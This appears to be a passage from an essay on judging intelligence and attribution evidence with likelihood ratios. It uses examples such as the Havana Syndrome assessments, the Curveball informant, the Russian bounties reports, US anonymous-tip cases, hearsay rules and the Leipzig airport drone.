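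| one | unlikely (low confidence) | roughly even chance that a foreign actor used a novel weapon to harm a small number of those affected (low) |
| one | unlikely (low confidence) | roughly even chance that a foreign actor has developed such a weapon, but unlikely that it used one in these incidents (low) |

Much of the 2023 case rested on the absence of evidence for an adversary. The agencies had searched for suspicious people near the sites and for patterns among the victims. In some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location and found no sign of an adversary, which is substantial evidence against one's involvement. One agency gave this less weight because US intelligence had failed to detect some adversaries' activities. That objection is relevant because it concerns how likely the search was to succeed.

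How far this should have moved a reader depends partly on what the agencies expected to find, because a conclusion that goes against expectations implies stronger evidence than one that confirms them. The agencies did not publish a starting probability, but there are hints that it was high. Early medical opinions had suggested a new kind of injury, and the National Intelligence Council wrote that these had shaped its whole approach. The CIA director, Bill Burns, came into the job expecting to find Russia behind the incidents and gradually changed his view, according to Lillis (2026), in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*.

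Suppose the five agencies started at even odds and ended at 12.5%, the middle of the official range for "very unlikely". Their odds fell to 1 to 7, so the implied ratio is one seventh. A reader who had given a 30% chance that a foreign actor caused at least some of the incidents would drop to about 6%, or to 14% with the square-root discount. The discount seems reasonable here because two agencies disagreed and cited gaps in collection.

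The January 2025 shift came from new reporting that two agencies thought showed progress in foreign research on directed-energy weapons. According to KEYT, two former intelligence officials identified one of these agencies as the National Security Agency. VOA's *US intelligence mostly rejects links between ‘Havana Syndrome,’ adversaries* (2025) reported that an intelligence official who briefed reporters called the change "subtle".

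Only one of the two agencies raised its estimate that somebody had *used* a weapon. Its move from the middle of "unlikely" (32.5%) to 50% roughly doubled the odds, and the same change would take the reader from 14% to 25%. There are good reasons to move less than that. The new reporting concerned what foreign actors could do, and it takes a further assumption to conclude that they did it. The same agency apparently thought it "likely", say 67%, that a foreign actor had a suitable radio-frequency weapon. If it put the chance of use at 50%, it must have thought there was about a 75% chance that an actor with the weapon had used it on Americans.

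The claim had also become easier to satisfy. In 2023 the main question was whether an adversary was responsible for the reported incidents, but in 2025 the agency was judging whether one had harmed "a small, undetermined subset" of the people affected. The new wording may explain part of the rise. The other five agencies judged even this weaker claim very unlikely and said that sensitive intelligence still pointed away from foreign involvement.

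If all seven agencies get equal weight and only one changed its assessment, the average ratio is about 1.1 and the reader's estimate rises from 14% to 15%. 15% is probably a little low, because "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, and an agency could increase its odds almost fivefold and still use the same term. An estimate between 15% and 20% would be a sensible use of the evidence.

Some people took much more from it. Marc Polymeropoulos, a retired CIA officer who fell ill in Moscow in 2017, told the Miami Herald that the assessment "now suggests the potential culpability of a foreign adversary". That is true of one agency's view, held with low confidence. Mike Turner, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said the new intelligence should completely change the assessment of adversaries' capabilities, and that intelligence was at least about capabilities.

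The National Intelligence Council also chose to evaluate only published findings, which worked in the other direction. Government-affiliated scientists had described unfinished experiments on whether radio signals can harm people, and recent limited studies had given mixed preliminary results. The rule is defensible, but it meant that readers of the assessment did not see all the evidence the government had.

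In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, rescinded both assessments. Lillis reported that Gabbard's office told the agencies the authors had selectively excluded intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis, relied on an ethically flawed medical study and limited collection "to maintain an analytic line which relied on absence of evidence". The last charge is the most damaging if it is true. Agencies that had stopped looking would have found nothing whether or not there was an attack, so finding nothing would be very weak evidence against one. The charge is hard to reconcile with the searches described in 2023, though those came before the second assessment.

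Withdrawing an assessment removes a reason for doubt but adds no evidence for the claim. If the charges are entirely right, the reader should undo both updates and go back to 30%. If the charges have an even chance of being right, the reader should be at about 23%. Going above 30% would require the excluded intelligence itself, which the public has not seen. The Washington Examiner column *Rick Crawford drags intelligence community toward Havana Syndrome truth*, which favoured the recall, complained that the Trump administration had been holding back Gabbard's own review.

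Rick Crawford, who had succeeded Turner as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called the assessments "flawed, fraudulent, and manufactured" in the committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard’s Recall* (2026). He had led the subcommittee that attacked the agencies' work in December 2024, so his reaction was predictable and adds almost no evidence beyond the recall itself.

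The agencies appear not to have published a replacement by early December 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate*, reports that a government task force is working on the subject and has brought in a phone-tracking company.

The journalists Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados blame Russia in a book that also accuses parts of the US government of a cover-up. The host of their radio interview in WXXI News' *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026) called their evidence convincing. An anonymous government source told the journalists that the weapon, unlike a pistol, leaves no traces, according to a review in Business Standard's *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026). If this is true, the agencies' failure to find traces is weaker evidence against a weapon, but the source's statement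 is not evidence that the weapon exists.

The journalists' strongest material is more specific. VOA reported that in 2024 the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, where they work, and two partner outlets used travel documents and phone records to connect numerous incidents with the presence of a Russian military intelligence unit. A US intelligence official replied that the claims did not hold up to scrutiny, but gave no details. The weight of these matches depends on how many incidents the journalists checked and how often members of the unit were in those cities anyway. If a member was in town on 5% of days, a search through 300 incidents would produce about 15 matches by chance, whereas 15 matches out of 20 incidents would be strong evidence.

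## Second-hand, repeated and anonymous reports

In the cable case, the embassy official heard the deckhand's story from his sister, who may have changed it. The embassy has to allow for that possibility before deciding how much weight to give the story.

### How a relay weakens evidence

Suppose the deckhand would say "yes, the captain had orders" in 80% of cases where that is true and 10% where it is false, so his "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 8. His sister passes on a "yes" 90% of the time. When he says no, she reports a "yes" 20% of the time, because she misheard him or prefers the better story.

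If the captain had orders, the official hears "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the captain had none, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The ratio of the two is about 2.8. The deckhand's own account would have raised a 10% belief to 47%, but his sister's version raises it to only 24%. A second relay as unreliable as his sister would reduce the ratio to 1.9.

Almost all of the damage comes from the invented yeses. If the sister forgot half of what her brother told her but never made anything up, the official would hear from her less often, but her "yes" would still have a ratio of 8 (40% against 5%). If she invented such a story only 1% of the time, the ratio would be 7.3. If she did so 20% of the time, the ratio could not exceed 4.5 (90% against 20%), even if her brother were never wrong. The most important question about someone who passes on a report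 is therefore how often they would have told the same story if the witness had not.

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, worked out the mathematics of such chains, which he called cascaded inference, in *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994). He pointed out that even a first-hand report is a chain. The deckhand had to see the captain clearly, believe what he saw rather than what he expected to see, and say what he believed. The ratio of 8 has to allow for failure at any of these steps.

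### Two witnesses, or one witness twice

If a cook on the same ship independently says the same thing and is as reliable as the deckhand, their likelihood ratios of 8 multiply to 64, which raises a 10% belief to 88%. If two newspapers each print the deckhand's story, the ratio is still 8 and the belief stays at 47%, because the second report is evidence only that the first newspaper didn't invent the interview.

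Dependence can also be partial. If there is an even chance that the cook is merely repeating the deckhand, the probability that both say yes is 72% if the captain had orders and 5.5% if he did not, a ratio of about 13. The cook's story still adds some evidence, but the possibility of copying removes most of its value.

Circular reporting happens when one claim reaches a reader by several routes and so seems to be independently confirmed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, published in 2005 by the presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq, describes an example. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the same deal. The documents were forged, and the CIA later concluded that the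 original reports were based on them, so their agreement with the reports was not independent confirmation.

The forgery was poor. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency spotted the problems as soon as it examined the papers, but CIA analysts had gone months without checking them.

Repeated reports can mislead even when none of them is forged. The WMD Commission noticed that the president's daily intelligence briefing could make a claim seem increasingly well confirmed by covering the same topic day after day, even when every item came from one source.

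### How hedges disappear

The relay calculation assumes that the sister passes on a plain yes or no. But if the deckhand said "I think so, but it was dark", she may well leave out that it was dark.

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured this loss in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, using online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on, with a bonus if they did so faithfully. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall and how reliable it sounded. Others heard either the original or a retelling and reported what they believed.

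Retelling a forecast removed 34% of the information about what it predicted and 91% of the information about its reliability. Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability. People who heard the original versions changed their beliefs about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, but people who heard retellings changed their beliefs about equally after both.

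The loss made weak forecasts seem more reliable after retelling and strong ones seem less reliable. Someone who hears a bare second-hand claim should therefore not assume that the original was hedged or that it was firm.

The speakers could recall the hedges when asked, and they considered them as important as the forecast itself, but the hedges didn't come to mind while they were talking. A reminder on the recording screen to mention both the forecast and its reliability eliminated the difference between the two losses. These were strangers retelling economic forecasts, so the percentages may not apply to spies or reporters, but the remedy is easy. The embassy official could ask the sister, "How sure was he?" Graeber and colleagues found that people almost never ask this in a large collection of everyday British conversations.

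### Curveball

Curveball, the informant whose invented claims misled US intelligence about Iraq, was an Iraqi chemical engineer. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. BND officers questioned him but would not let the Americans do so, saying he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. The BND sent accounts of what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the service distributed almost 100 reports based on his claims.

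US analysts were reading an American summary of a German account of what an Iraqi had said. A Senate inquiry found that translation had led to some misunderstandings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*.

Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and did not try to check Curveball. It thought the source was validated if the analysts found his information credible. They did, because it was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed about Iraq. But Curveball was a chemical engineer, and a competent one could have made up a plausible design. Nobody on the American side had established whether he had seen what he described.

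There were plenty of warnings:

- In May 2000 an American official met Curveball to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The medical evidence was inconclusive, but the official noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.
- In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
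- In April 2002 another foreign service said that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
- In the autumn of 2002 a German intelligence representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up. The representative added that his service would deny this in public.

The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the case against Iraq had other sources. Meanwhile the official wording hardened:

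| Date | Author or speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | US intelligence report | a single credible source "suggests" that Iraq has made biological agents, but this is unconfirmed |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq continues to produce at least three agents |
| September 2002 | George Tenet, CIA director | "we know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |
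| February 2003 | Colin Powell, Secretary of State | "There can be no doubt" that Iraq has them |

The 2002 estimate attributed its claims about mobile factories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three, who supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts started using it again in July. Another retracted his story in 2003. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". This apparently meant only that his information was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it as a judgement of the man.

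In December 2002 a CIA manager who dealt with the Germans argued at a heated meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball properly. She said the supposed corroboration proved only that he had been to the site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The analyst who covered Iraq's biological weapons defended him and prevailed. A memo summarising the meeting played down the doubts. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's office in the country concerned warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify his information.

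It is unclear how far up the warnings went. The division chief says he told the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. He says he also mentioned problems with the reporting to Tenet by telephone the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin does not remember the conversation, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball. The WMD Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the doubts. It also observed that criticism of Curveball softened when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. Forgetfulness may explain part of that, but officials also had reasons to avoid an awkward subject just before a war.

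On 5 February 2003 Powell told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness had described the factories and that three other sources corroborated his account, according to the White House transcript (2003). A listener who gave each source a likelihood ratio of 8 and assumed they were independent would have multiplied the odds by about 4,100. Removing the known fabricator reduces that to 512. If there was also an even chance that Curveball would have told his story whatever the truth was, his ratio falls from 8 to 1.6 and the total to about 105. That total still gives too much weight to the other two sources, who had each provided a single report.

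The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that the BND officer in charge of the case was aghast at the speech. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says German intelligence had refused to certify the material.

After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year his secret project supposedly began. He claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed twelve people in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. A declassified CIA memo concluded that he had fabricated his access to the project and that his manner suggested a well-rehearsed story. The agency suspected that he had lied to get permanent asylum.

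The WMD Commission did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq still had such weapons, given its history of hiding them. But the analysts used that suspicion as a reason to believe Curveball, and then used his claims as a reason to be more certain of it. This is also circular reporting, although it happened in the analysts' own reasoning.

### Alleged Russian bounties in Afghanistan

On 26 June 2020 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had offered Taliban-linked militants bounties for killing US and allied troops. The first reports were hedged. According to *Russia Spies Aided Taliban Attacks, U.S. Intel Says* (2020), an AFP summary in The Moscow Times, militants were believed to have collected some money, but it was unclear whether any particular killing was connected to it.

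An Associated Press story, WHYY's *AP sources*, also relied on unnamed officials. It reported that commandos had found about $500,000 in a Taliban outpost, which added to the suspicions. Two news organisations reported that officials held the same view, which is decent evidence that they did. But it is little evidence that the view was right, because the officials may all have read the same intelligence.

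The defence secretary, Mark Esper, told lawmakers in July that the reports were not corroborated, according to Military Times (2021). Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, at first stressed that his remarks applied only if "the Times report is true", according to MPR News' *Biden slams Trump over reported bounties placed on U.S. troops* (2020). In an October debate, he dropped that condition and said that Putin was paying bounties to kill American soldiers.

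Biden's own administration restored the hedge. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), held on 15 April, an official said that US intelligence had "low to moderate confidence" that Russian officers had sought to encourage such attacks, including with money. The official said confidence was not higher because the judgement relied partly on what detainees had said and because Afghanistan was a difficult place to collect intelligence. The sanctions announced that day were for other Russian activities.

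The Dispatch's *The Russia Bounty Story Was Always Murky* pointed out that "sought to encourage" does not mean the money led to any attack. But the headline of Task & Purpose's *Russian bounties on US troops are probably BS* was too dismissive, because it treated low confidence as disbelief.

In May 2021, The New York Times' *Russian Spy Team Left Traces That Bolstered C.I.A.'s Bounty Judgment* reported that detained members of a criminal network linked to the Taliban had told interrogators they *had heard* Russians were offering money. The story had therefore passed from whoever told the detainees, to the detainees, to their interrogators before CIA analysts assessed it. The article also said that the US had no evidence that the Kremlin directed the operation.

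The analysts had better evidence than hearsay for part of the story. Savage (2021), who co-wrote the article, reported in a thread in *Charlie Savage's Twitter Archive* that the agencies had "high confidence" that the network's leaders had been working with the Russian unit. That makes the bounty story more plausible, since people working with the unit could have learned of an offer, but it doesn't establish that there was one.

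The agencies split over a similar gap. According to The Insider's January 2025 investigation *Afgantsy Redux*, they agreed that the GRU was sending the Taliban money but disagreed about what the money was for. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had moderate confidence that it paid for killings, and the National Security Agency had low confidence. "Low to moderate" therefore probably summarized their disagreement. A bank transfer is good evidence of payment, but it would look much the same whether Russia was paying for killings or for general goodwill.

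The Moscow Times' *Russia's GRU Paid Taliban to Target US Forces in Afghanistan* (2025) reported that new findings from The Insider corroborate the 2020 story. Some of them do, because they don't depend on what prisoners said. The Insider used leaked emails from three members of the GRU unit, along with travel and telephone data, to map a network of Afghan couriers. But the figure of $200,000 for each dead soldier came from former Afghan intelligence officials, who based their conclusions on thirteen detained members of the network. The 2020 story also drew on Afghan interrogations, so these officials may be repeating the original evidence rather than adding to it.

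Reports also still conflict over who financed a truck bombing at Bagram Airbase in December 2019. The Insider says the GRU did, while American sources had told CNN in August 2020 that the money came from Iran. The new evidence makes a Russian payment programme considerably more likely than it looked in 2021, but it is weaker evidence of how much was paid per death and who paid for which attack.

### Anonymous to whom?

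The officials on the April 2021 press call were anonymous to the public, but the reporters knew who they were. A reporter who knows a source's name can find out whether the source was in a position to know, check the source's past tips and ask follow-up questions. An editor can check whether two articles rely on the same person. A source who lies also risks losing the reporter's trust, and perhaps their own job.

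When a newspaper quotes an anonymous source, the reader gets the report second-hand, and the newspaper's record on similar stories is the best guide to how reliable its checking is. The newspaper can help by printing how the source knows. "An official who read the interrogation reports" is far more informative than "a person familiar with the matter", and it usually doesn't reveal who the source is.

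A source who is anonymous to everyone, like the writer of the unsigned email about the captain, has no known record and little to fear from lying, so the message can be judged only by its contents. A source can also be known to some people but effectively anonymous to those who rely on him, as Curveball was. The Germans knew who he was, but the American analysts had only a code name and a stack of reports.

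### Which details support a tip

US courts have had to decide how much weight to give an anonymous tip, because police need some evidence before they stop or search anyone. Johnson-Liu explains that judges consider how the informant knows (the "basis of knowledge") and whether the informant is honest ("veracity"). Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an unsigned letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. It said that the wife would drive their car to Florida and that the husband would fly down a few days later and drive it back full of drugs. Police confirmed that the husband flew to Florida, spent the night in a room registered to his wife and set off north by car the next morning. The Supreme Court held that the letter and these observations together justified a search warrant. Few people could have known the couple's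 travel plans in advance, unlike their address.

The letter's one error was saying the wife would fly home, when she was in the car. The Court did not require every detail to be right, and a reader shouldn't either. The question is whether someone without inside knowledge could have got so much right.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), by contrast, the Court ruled unanimously that a search based on an anonymous tip was unlawful. The caller had said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found a young man in a plaid shirt there, searched him and found a gun. The tip turned out to be true, but it was still not good evidence, because anyone who walked past could have described his shirt. The match helped police find the right person but did not show that the caller knew about a gun. An honest caller and a malicious one would have described the shirt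 equally well, so that detail has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

*Navarette v. California* (2014) was a harder case, and the Court split 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Navarette v. California*. A caller told the emergency services that a silver Ford pickup had just run her off the road, and gave its licence number. Police found the truck, stopped it on suspicion of drunk driving and found marijuana. According to the UNC School of Government's *Navarette v. California*, the majority thought her report implied that she had seen the dangerous driving herself, whereas the caller in *J.L.* had given no reason to think he or she had seen the gun.

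According to Radford University's *Navarette v. California*, Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that police had confirmed only what anyone on that highway would have known. He contrasted this with *Alabama v. White* (1990), in which police had watched a woman leave home and drive towards a motel, as an anonymous caller had predicted. He also thought the *Navarette* caller had time to make up or embellish her story. In the text published by the U.S. Supreme Court, he warned readers not to be deceived by the majority's assurance that it was following earlier cases.

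Scalia was right that finding the truck on the road showed only that the caller had seen it, not that it had run her off the road. The majority also argued that callers are less likely to lie when they know emergency calls are recorded and traceable. That argument concerns her honesty, and finding the truck adds almost nothing to it. Police had also followed the truck for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, which was weak evidence that the driver was not drunk.

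A correct prediction of someone's movements is only limited evidence that an accusation against them is true. A jealous former partner might know exactly when a woman will leave for a motel and invent the claim that she is carrying drugs. The prediction shows that the source knows about her life, but how far it supports the accusation still depends on how likely such an insider is to lie.

The CIA manager made a similar argument about Curveball in December 2002. Satellite images confirmed the locations of the buildings Curveball had described, but a former visitor would know those whether or not the buildings contained weapons. The route of the trucks was a better test, because someone who had watched them come and go should have known where they could drive. Curveball failed that test because a wall blocked the route he described. The analysts still treated the buildings as corroboration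 and explained away the wall.

### The hearsay rule

In law, hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. If a woman testifies that her brother said he saw the captain receive orders, his statement is hearsay when it is used to prove that the captain received them, but not when it is used only to show that the brother was talking about the case in public.

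Common-law courts traditionally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Suppose a woman testifies about what her brother told her he saw a captain do. The brother was not under oath when he spoke to her, the jury cannot watch him, and the captain's lawyer cannot cross-examine him about how dark it was or whether he had a grudge. The lawyer can question the sister, but she can only say what she heard. Judges have also worried that jurors would give second-hand evidence too much weight.

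The obvious objection to the rule is that it throws away useful evidence. The sister's "yes" had a ratio of 2.8, which is weak but not worthless, and several weak items from independent people can add up to a strong case. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham similarly argued in the nineteenth century that courts should hear inferior evidence when they could get nothing better, but be careful how far they trusted it. The rule's many exceptions allow some of what he wanted. For example, American courts can admit an "excited utterance", something a person blurted out under the stress of a startling event, on the theory that the person had no time to invent it.

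A better defence of the rule is that it pushes prosecutors to produce the first-hand witness. If courts accepted the sister's version as readily as her brother's, a prosecutor who knew that the brother would do badly under questioning could call her instead. A newspaper reader cannot summon anyone, so a reader who ignored second-hand reports would only lose information. But the reader can still ask why the first-hand witness is missing. There is reason to doubt the story if the deckhand is in port and refuses to repeat it, but not if the deckhand is simply away at sea.

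England largely stopped excluding hearsay in civil cases with the Civil Evidence Act 1995, which lets judges hear it and decide how much weight to give it. Under the Act, they should consider, among other things, whether it would have been reasonable to call the original witness, whether that person made the statement soon after the event, whether the statement was relayed more than once, and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent the facts.

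## Weak and strong attributions of responsibility

People who retell a claim often leave out how sure the original speaker was. They may also change the accusation itself, which is harder to notice because every hedge can remain. For example, "The ship that cut the cable was probably linked to the neighbouring government" becomes "the neighbouring government probably cut the cable".

Readers of an attribution, meaning a statement of who is responsible for an act, need to judge separately how sure the speaker is and how much responsibility the speaker alleges. For example, an agency might be almost certain that a government tolerated what a ship's crew did, but think it unlikely that the president told them to do it.

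### From "of Russian origin" to "ordered by the leader"

The table puts common wordings in order of how much they allege.

| Wording | The least it can mean | In the cable case |
|---|---|---|
| of that country's origin | an object or person came from there | a shipyard there built the ship |
| linked to the government | there is some connection | the ship's owner once had a navy contract |
| tolerated | the government knew and chose not to stop it | the coastguard had a warning and let the ship sail |
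| supported | the government gave money, equipment or information | the security service paid for the fuel |
| directed | a state service told the perpetrators what to do | an officer told the captain where to anchor |
| ordered by the leader | the head of government personally commanded it | the president told the service to have the cable cut |

"Linked to" causes the most trouble. It is true of every row below it, so an official who knows only about the navy contract can use it, and so can one who has a recording of the president. "Origin" describes where an object came from, and the object may have changed hands since.

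*Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) gives a finer scale for cyberattacks, with ten categories. The first two cover governments that try to stop attacks coming from their country, and differ in whether the government is able to. The next five cover governments that ignore the attackers, encourage them, give them some support, coordinate them or order them to attack. In the last three, the state's own forces take part, as rogue units, under proper command or together with outsiders. None of the categories distinguishes between a decision made by a colonel and one made by a president.

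Healey thought policymakers often needed to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?". He criticised analysts for believing they could not name a responsible country until technical work had identified the attacking machines. He has a point, because a government can sometimes show that another state ignored repeated requests to shut down a criminal server, even if nobody knows who was using it. But his approach starts from the territory an attack came from, and attackers often route their traffic through other countries.

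A connection also does not show whose idea an action was. In a paper on state threats reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), researchers warn that groups linked to a state do not always act at its behest.

### The Leipzig drone

On the evening of 4 August 2026, German authorities found a quadcopter carrying unexploded plastic explosive near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, spoke of a well-equipped foreign actor but did not name one.

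Unnamed US officials went further within days. *US intelligence links drone at Leipzig airport to Russia* (Kostina and Petrenko, 2026) says the Wall Street Journal reported, citing two of them, that the drone was "believed to be linked to the Russian government". CBS News' *U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions* says officials also said the US assessed the drone "to be of Russian origin".

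Taken literally, "of Russian origin" describes where the drone came from, not who sent it. The explosive was reportedly Semtex, a Czech product, and nobody blamed the Czech government. The officials may well have meant that the whole operation came from Russia, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that. CBS News placed it just after a warning that President Putin might be increasingly willing to authorise provocative actions, so a reader could easily conclude that he had authorised this one, though no official in the article said so.

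Other outlets strengthened the claim. The Guardian's *US intelligence ‘believes Russia was behind Leipzig airport drone bomb’* (2026) replaced the claim of a link with the claim that Russia was behind the attack. The Washington Examiner's *US intelligence suspects Russia behind explosive drone plot at German airport* said the Journal had reported that the Russian government *owned* the drone. All these versions kept "believes", so none looks more certain than the original.

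On 26 August a US source said that the drone's structure and explosives were "typical" of devices used by Russia's GRU, according to ABC News' *Explosive drone at German airport linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *US intel links explosive drone found at German airport to Russia's military* described this as signs that the GRU had *produced* the drone. A typical design is strong evidence of that if only the GRU could build such a drone, but weak evidence if anyone could copy the design from a video.

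Germany formally blamed Russia on 1 September. Moulson (2026) reported in *Germany blames Russia for attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* that Dobrindt said intelligence pointed to people "who acted on behalf of Russian state entities", without saying which entities. The foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said that "the Russian leadership decided deliberately" to damage relations with Germany. Dobrindt alleged that some part of the state directed those people, while Wadephul alleged a decision near the top. English readers also could not be sure how certain Dobrindt was, because Moulson reported him as saying that the findings "prove" Russian responsibility, while DW used "substantiate".

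Later reports supported the claim that a Russian state service was involved. According to Népszava's Hungarian report, *GRU-ügynökig vezet a lipcsei repülőtér elleni robbanódrónos merénylet ügyének nyomozása*, German newspapers and broadcasters identified a Russian suspect, who had handled the logistics, as a GRU man. The report traced their story to secret investigation files. In October, Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026), in *The GRU’s dud drone*, complained that earlier coverage had lacked concrete evidence and said they had found direct proof of a GRU operation. Russia denies any involvement.

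People who read "of Russian origin" as "Russia did it" were probably right, but the phrase alone didn't justify that conclusion. Similarly, the police in *Florida v. J.L.* found a gun after a tip that gave them no good reason to expect one. The evidence about who in Moscow approved the attack is much weaker than the evidence about the GRU.

### Why each step up lowers the probability

Suppose investigators think there is a 90% chance that a certain group carried out an attack. If it did, they see a 70% chance that it was working for a state service. If it was, they see a 50% chance that the country's leaders ordered the attack. Out of 1,000 such cases, the group would be guilty in 900, working for the service in 630, and acting on the leaders' orders in 315.

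| Claim | Calculation | Probability | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| the group did it | 0.9 | 90% | very likely |
| the group did it for a state service | 0.9 × 0.7 | 63% | likely |
| the leaders ordered it through that service | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 | about 32% | unlikely |

The same investigators can therefore honestly call one version of the accusation "very likely" and another "unlikely" on the same evidence. Adding a condition can never raise the probability, because every case in which the group did it on the leaders' orders is also a case in which the group did it. The probability stays the same only if the added condition is certain to hold.

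Multiplying the percentages works only if each one assumes that the previous claim is true. If the investigators' 50% is already the overall chance that the leaders ordered this group to do it, then 50% is the final answer, and multiplying it by 0.9 and 0.7 would count the same doubts twice.

The stronger claim must also imply the weaker one. "Ordered by the Kremlin" does not imply "of Russian origin", since the Kremlin could order an attack with a Chinese drone. So someone could sensibly think it more likely that Russia's leaders ordered the Leipzig attack than that a Russian factory made the drone.

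New evidence can bear on a claim at any level. A genuine recording of a president ordering a group to attack would make the claims about both the president and the group much more probable. The rule compares claims only given the same evidence.

People often judge a detailed claim more likely than the broader claim that includes it, because the extra detail makes a better story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a 1982 study of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension. The second group gave the higher figure, about 0.5% against 0.1%, although its scenario was only one of the ways the first could come true. The invasion made a suspension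 seem more likely by supplying a reason for it, and a leader's motive can do the same for an accusation.

### Litvinenko, Skripal and Khashoggi

Three official attributions of attacks on individuals show how much the wording can vary.

| Case | About those who carried it out, or their state | About the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Litvinenko (UK inquiry, 2016) | "sure" that two men poisoned him; "strong probability" that Russia's security service directed it | Putin "probably approved" it |
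| Skripal (UK government, 2018) | "highly likely" that Russia was responsible | "almost certainly" approved at a senior level outside the GRU |
| Khashoggi (US intelligence, 2021) | high confidence that named people took part or were otherwise responsible | the crown prince "approved" an operation "to capture or kill" |

Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, died in London in November 2006 after drinking tea laced with radioactive polonium. Sir Robert Owen, the judge who chaired The Litvinenko Inquiry (2016), defined his terms in advance. "I am sure" meant the criminal standard of proof, "I find" meant the balance of probabilities, and "possible" meant he had made no finding.

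Owen was less certain about responsibility higher up the chain of command. UK Human Rights Blog's *Litvinenko* (2016) quotes his conclusions. He was sure that Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun put the polonium in the teapot, intending to kill, and that they acted for others. He thought there was a strong probability that Lugovoy acted under FSB direction. Nikolai Patrushev was head of the FSB at the time, and Owen concluded that the FSB operation was "probably approved by Mr Patrushev and also by President Putin".

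Owen probably meant in that last sentence that the whole claim, FSB direction and Putin's approval together, was more than 50% likely, because the fuller version in BBC News' *Litvinenko inquiry* begins "Taking full account of all the evidence" and uses "I find". If FSB direction was 80% likely, the chance of approval given an FSB operation must then have been above 62.5%. But the sentence could also mean that Putin probably approved the killing *assuming* it was an FSB operation, in which case the overall probability could be below half. With an 80% chance of FSB direction and a 60% chance of approval given that direction, it would be 48%.

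Owen also concluded that the scientific evidence about the polonium's source did not, on its own, show that it even probably came from Russia. The physicist Norman Dombey argued that it must have come from Russian facilities. Another scientist, known as A1, replied that many research reactors could have made enough of it. Dombey accepted that this was possible, though he still thought a Russian source highly likely. Owen did consider the use of polonium a strong indicator that some state was involved, because such reactors are generally under state control and ordinary criminals would have used something simpler.

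Owen was just as strict with a man who claimed to be an FSB major and to have left a container of polonium in a locker at Innsbruck station. He disregarded the story as too doubtful, and added that it would have helped little even if true, since nothing connected the container with London or the two suspects. The case for FSB direction rested on other things, including Russian state motives, the deaths of other critics, the suspects' lack of a personal grudge and secret evidence that the public cannot assess.

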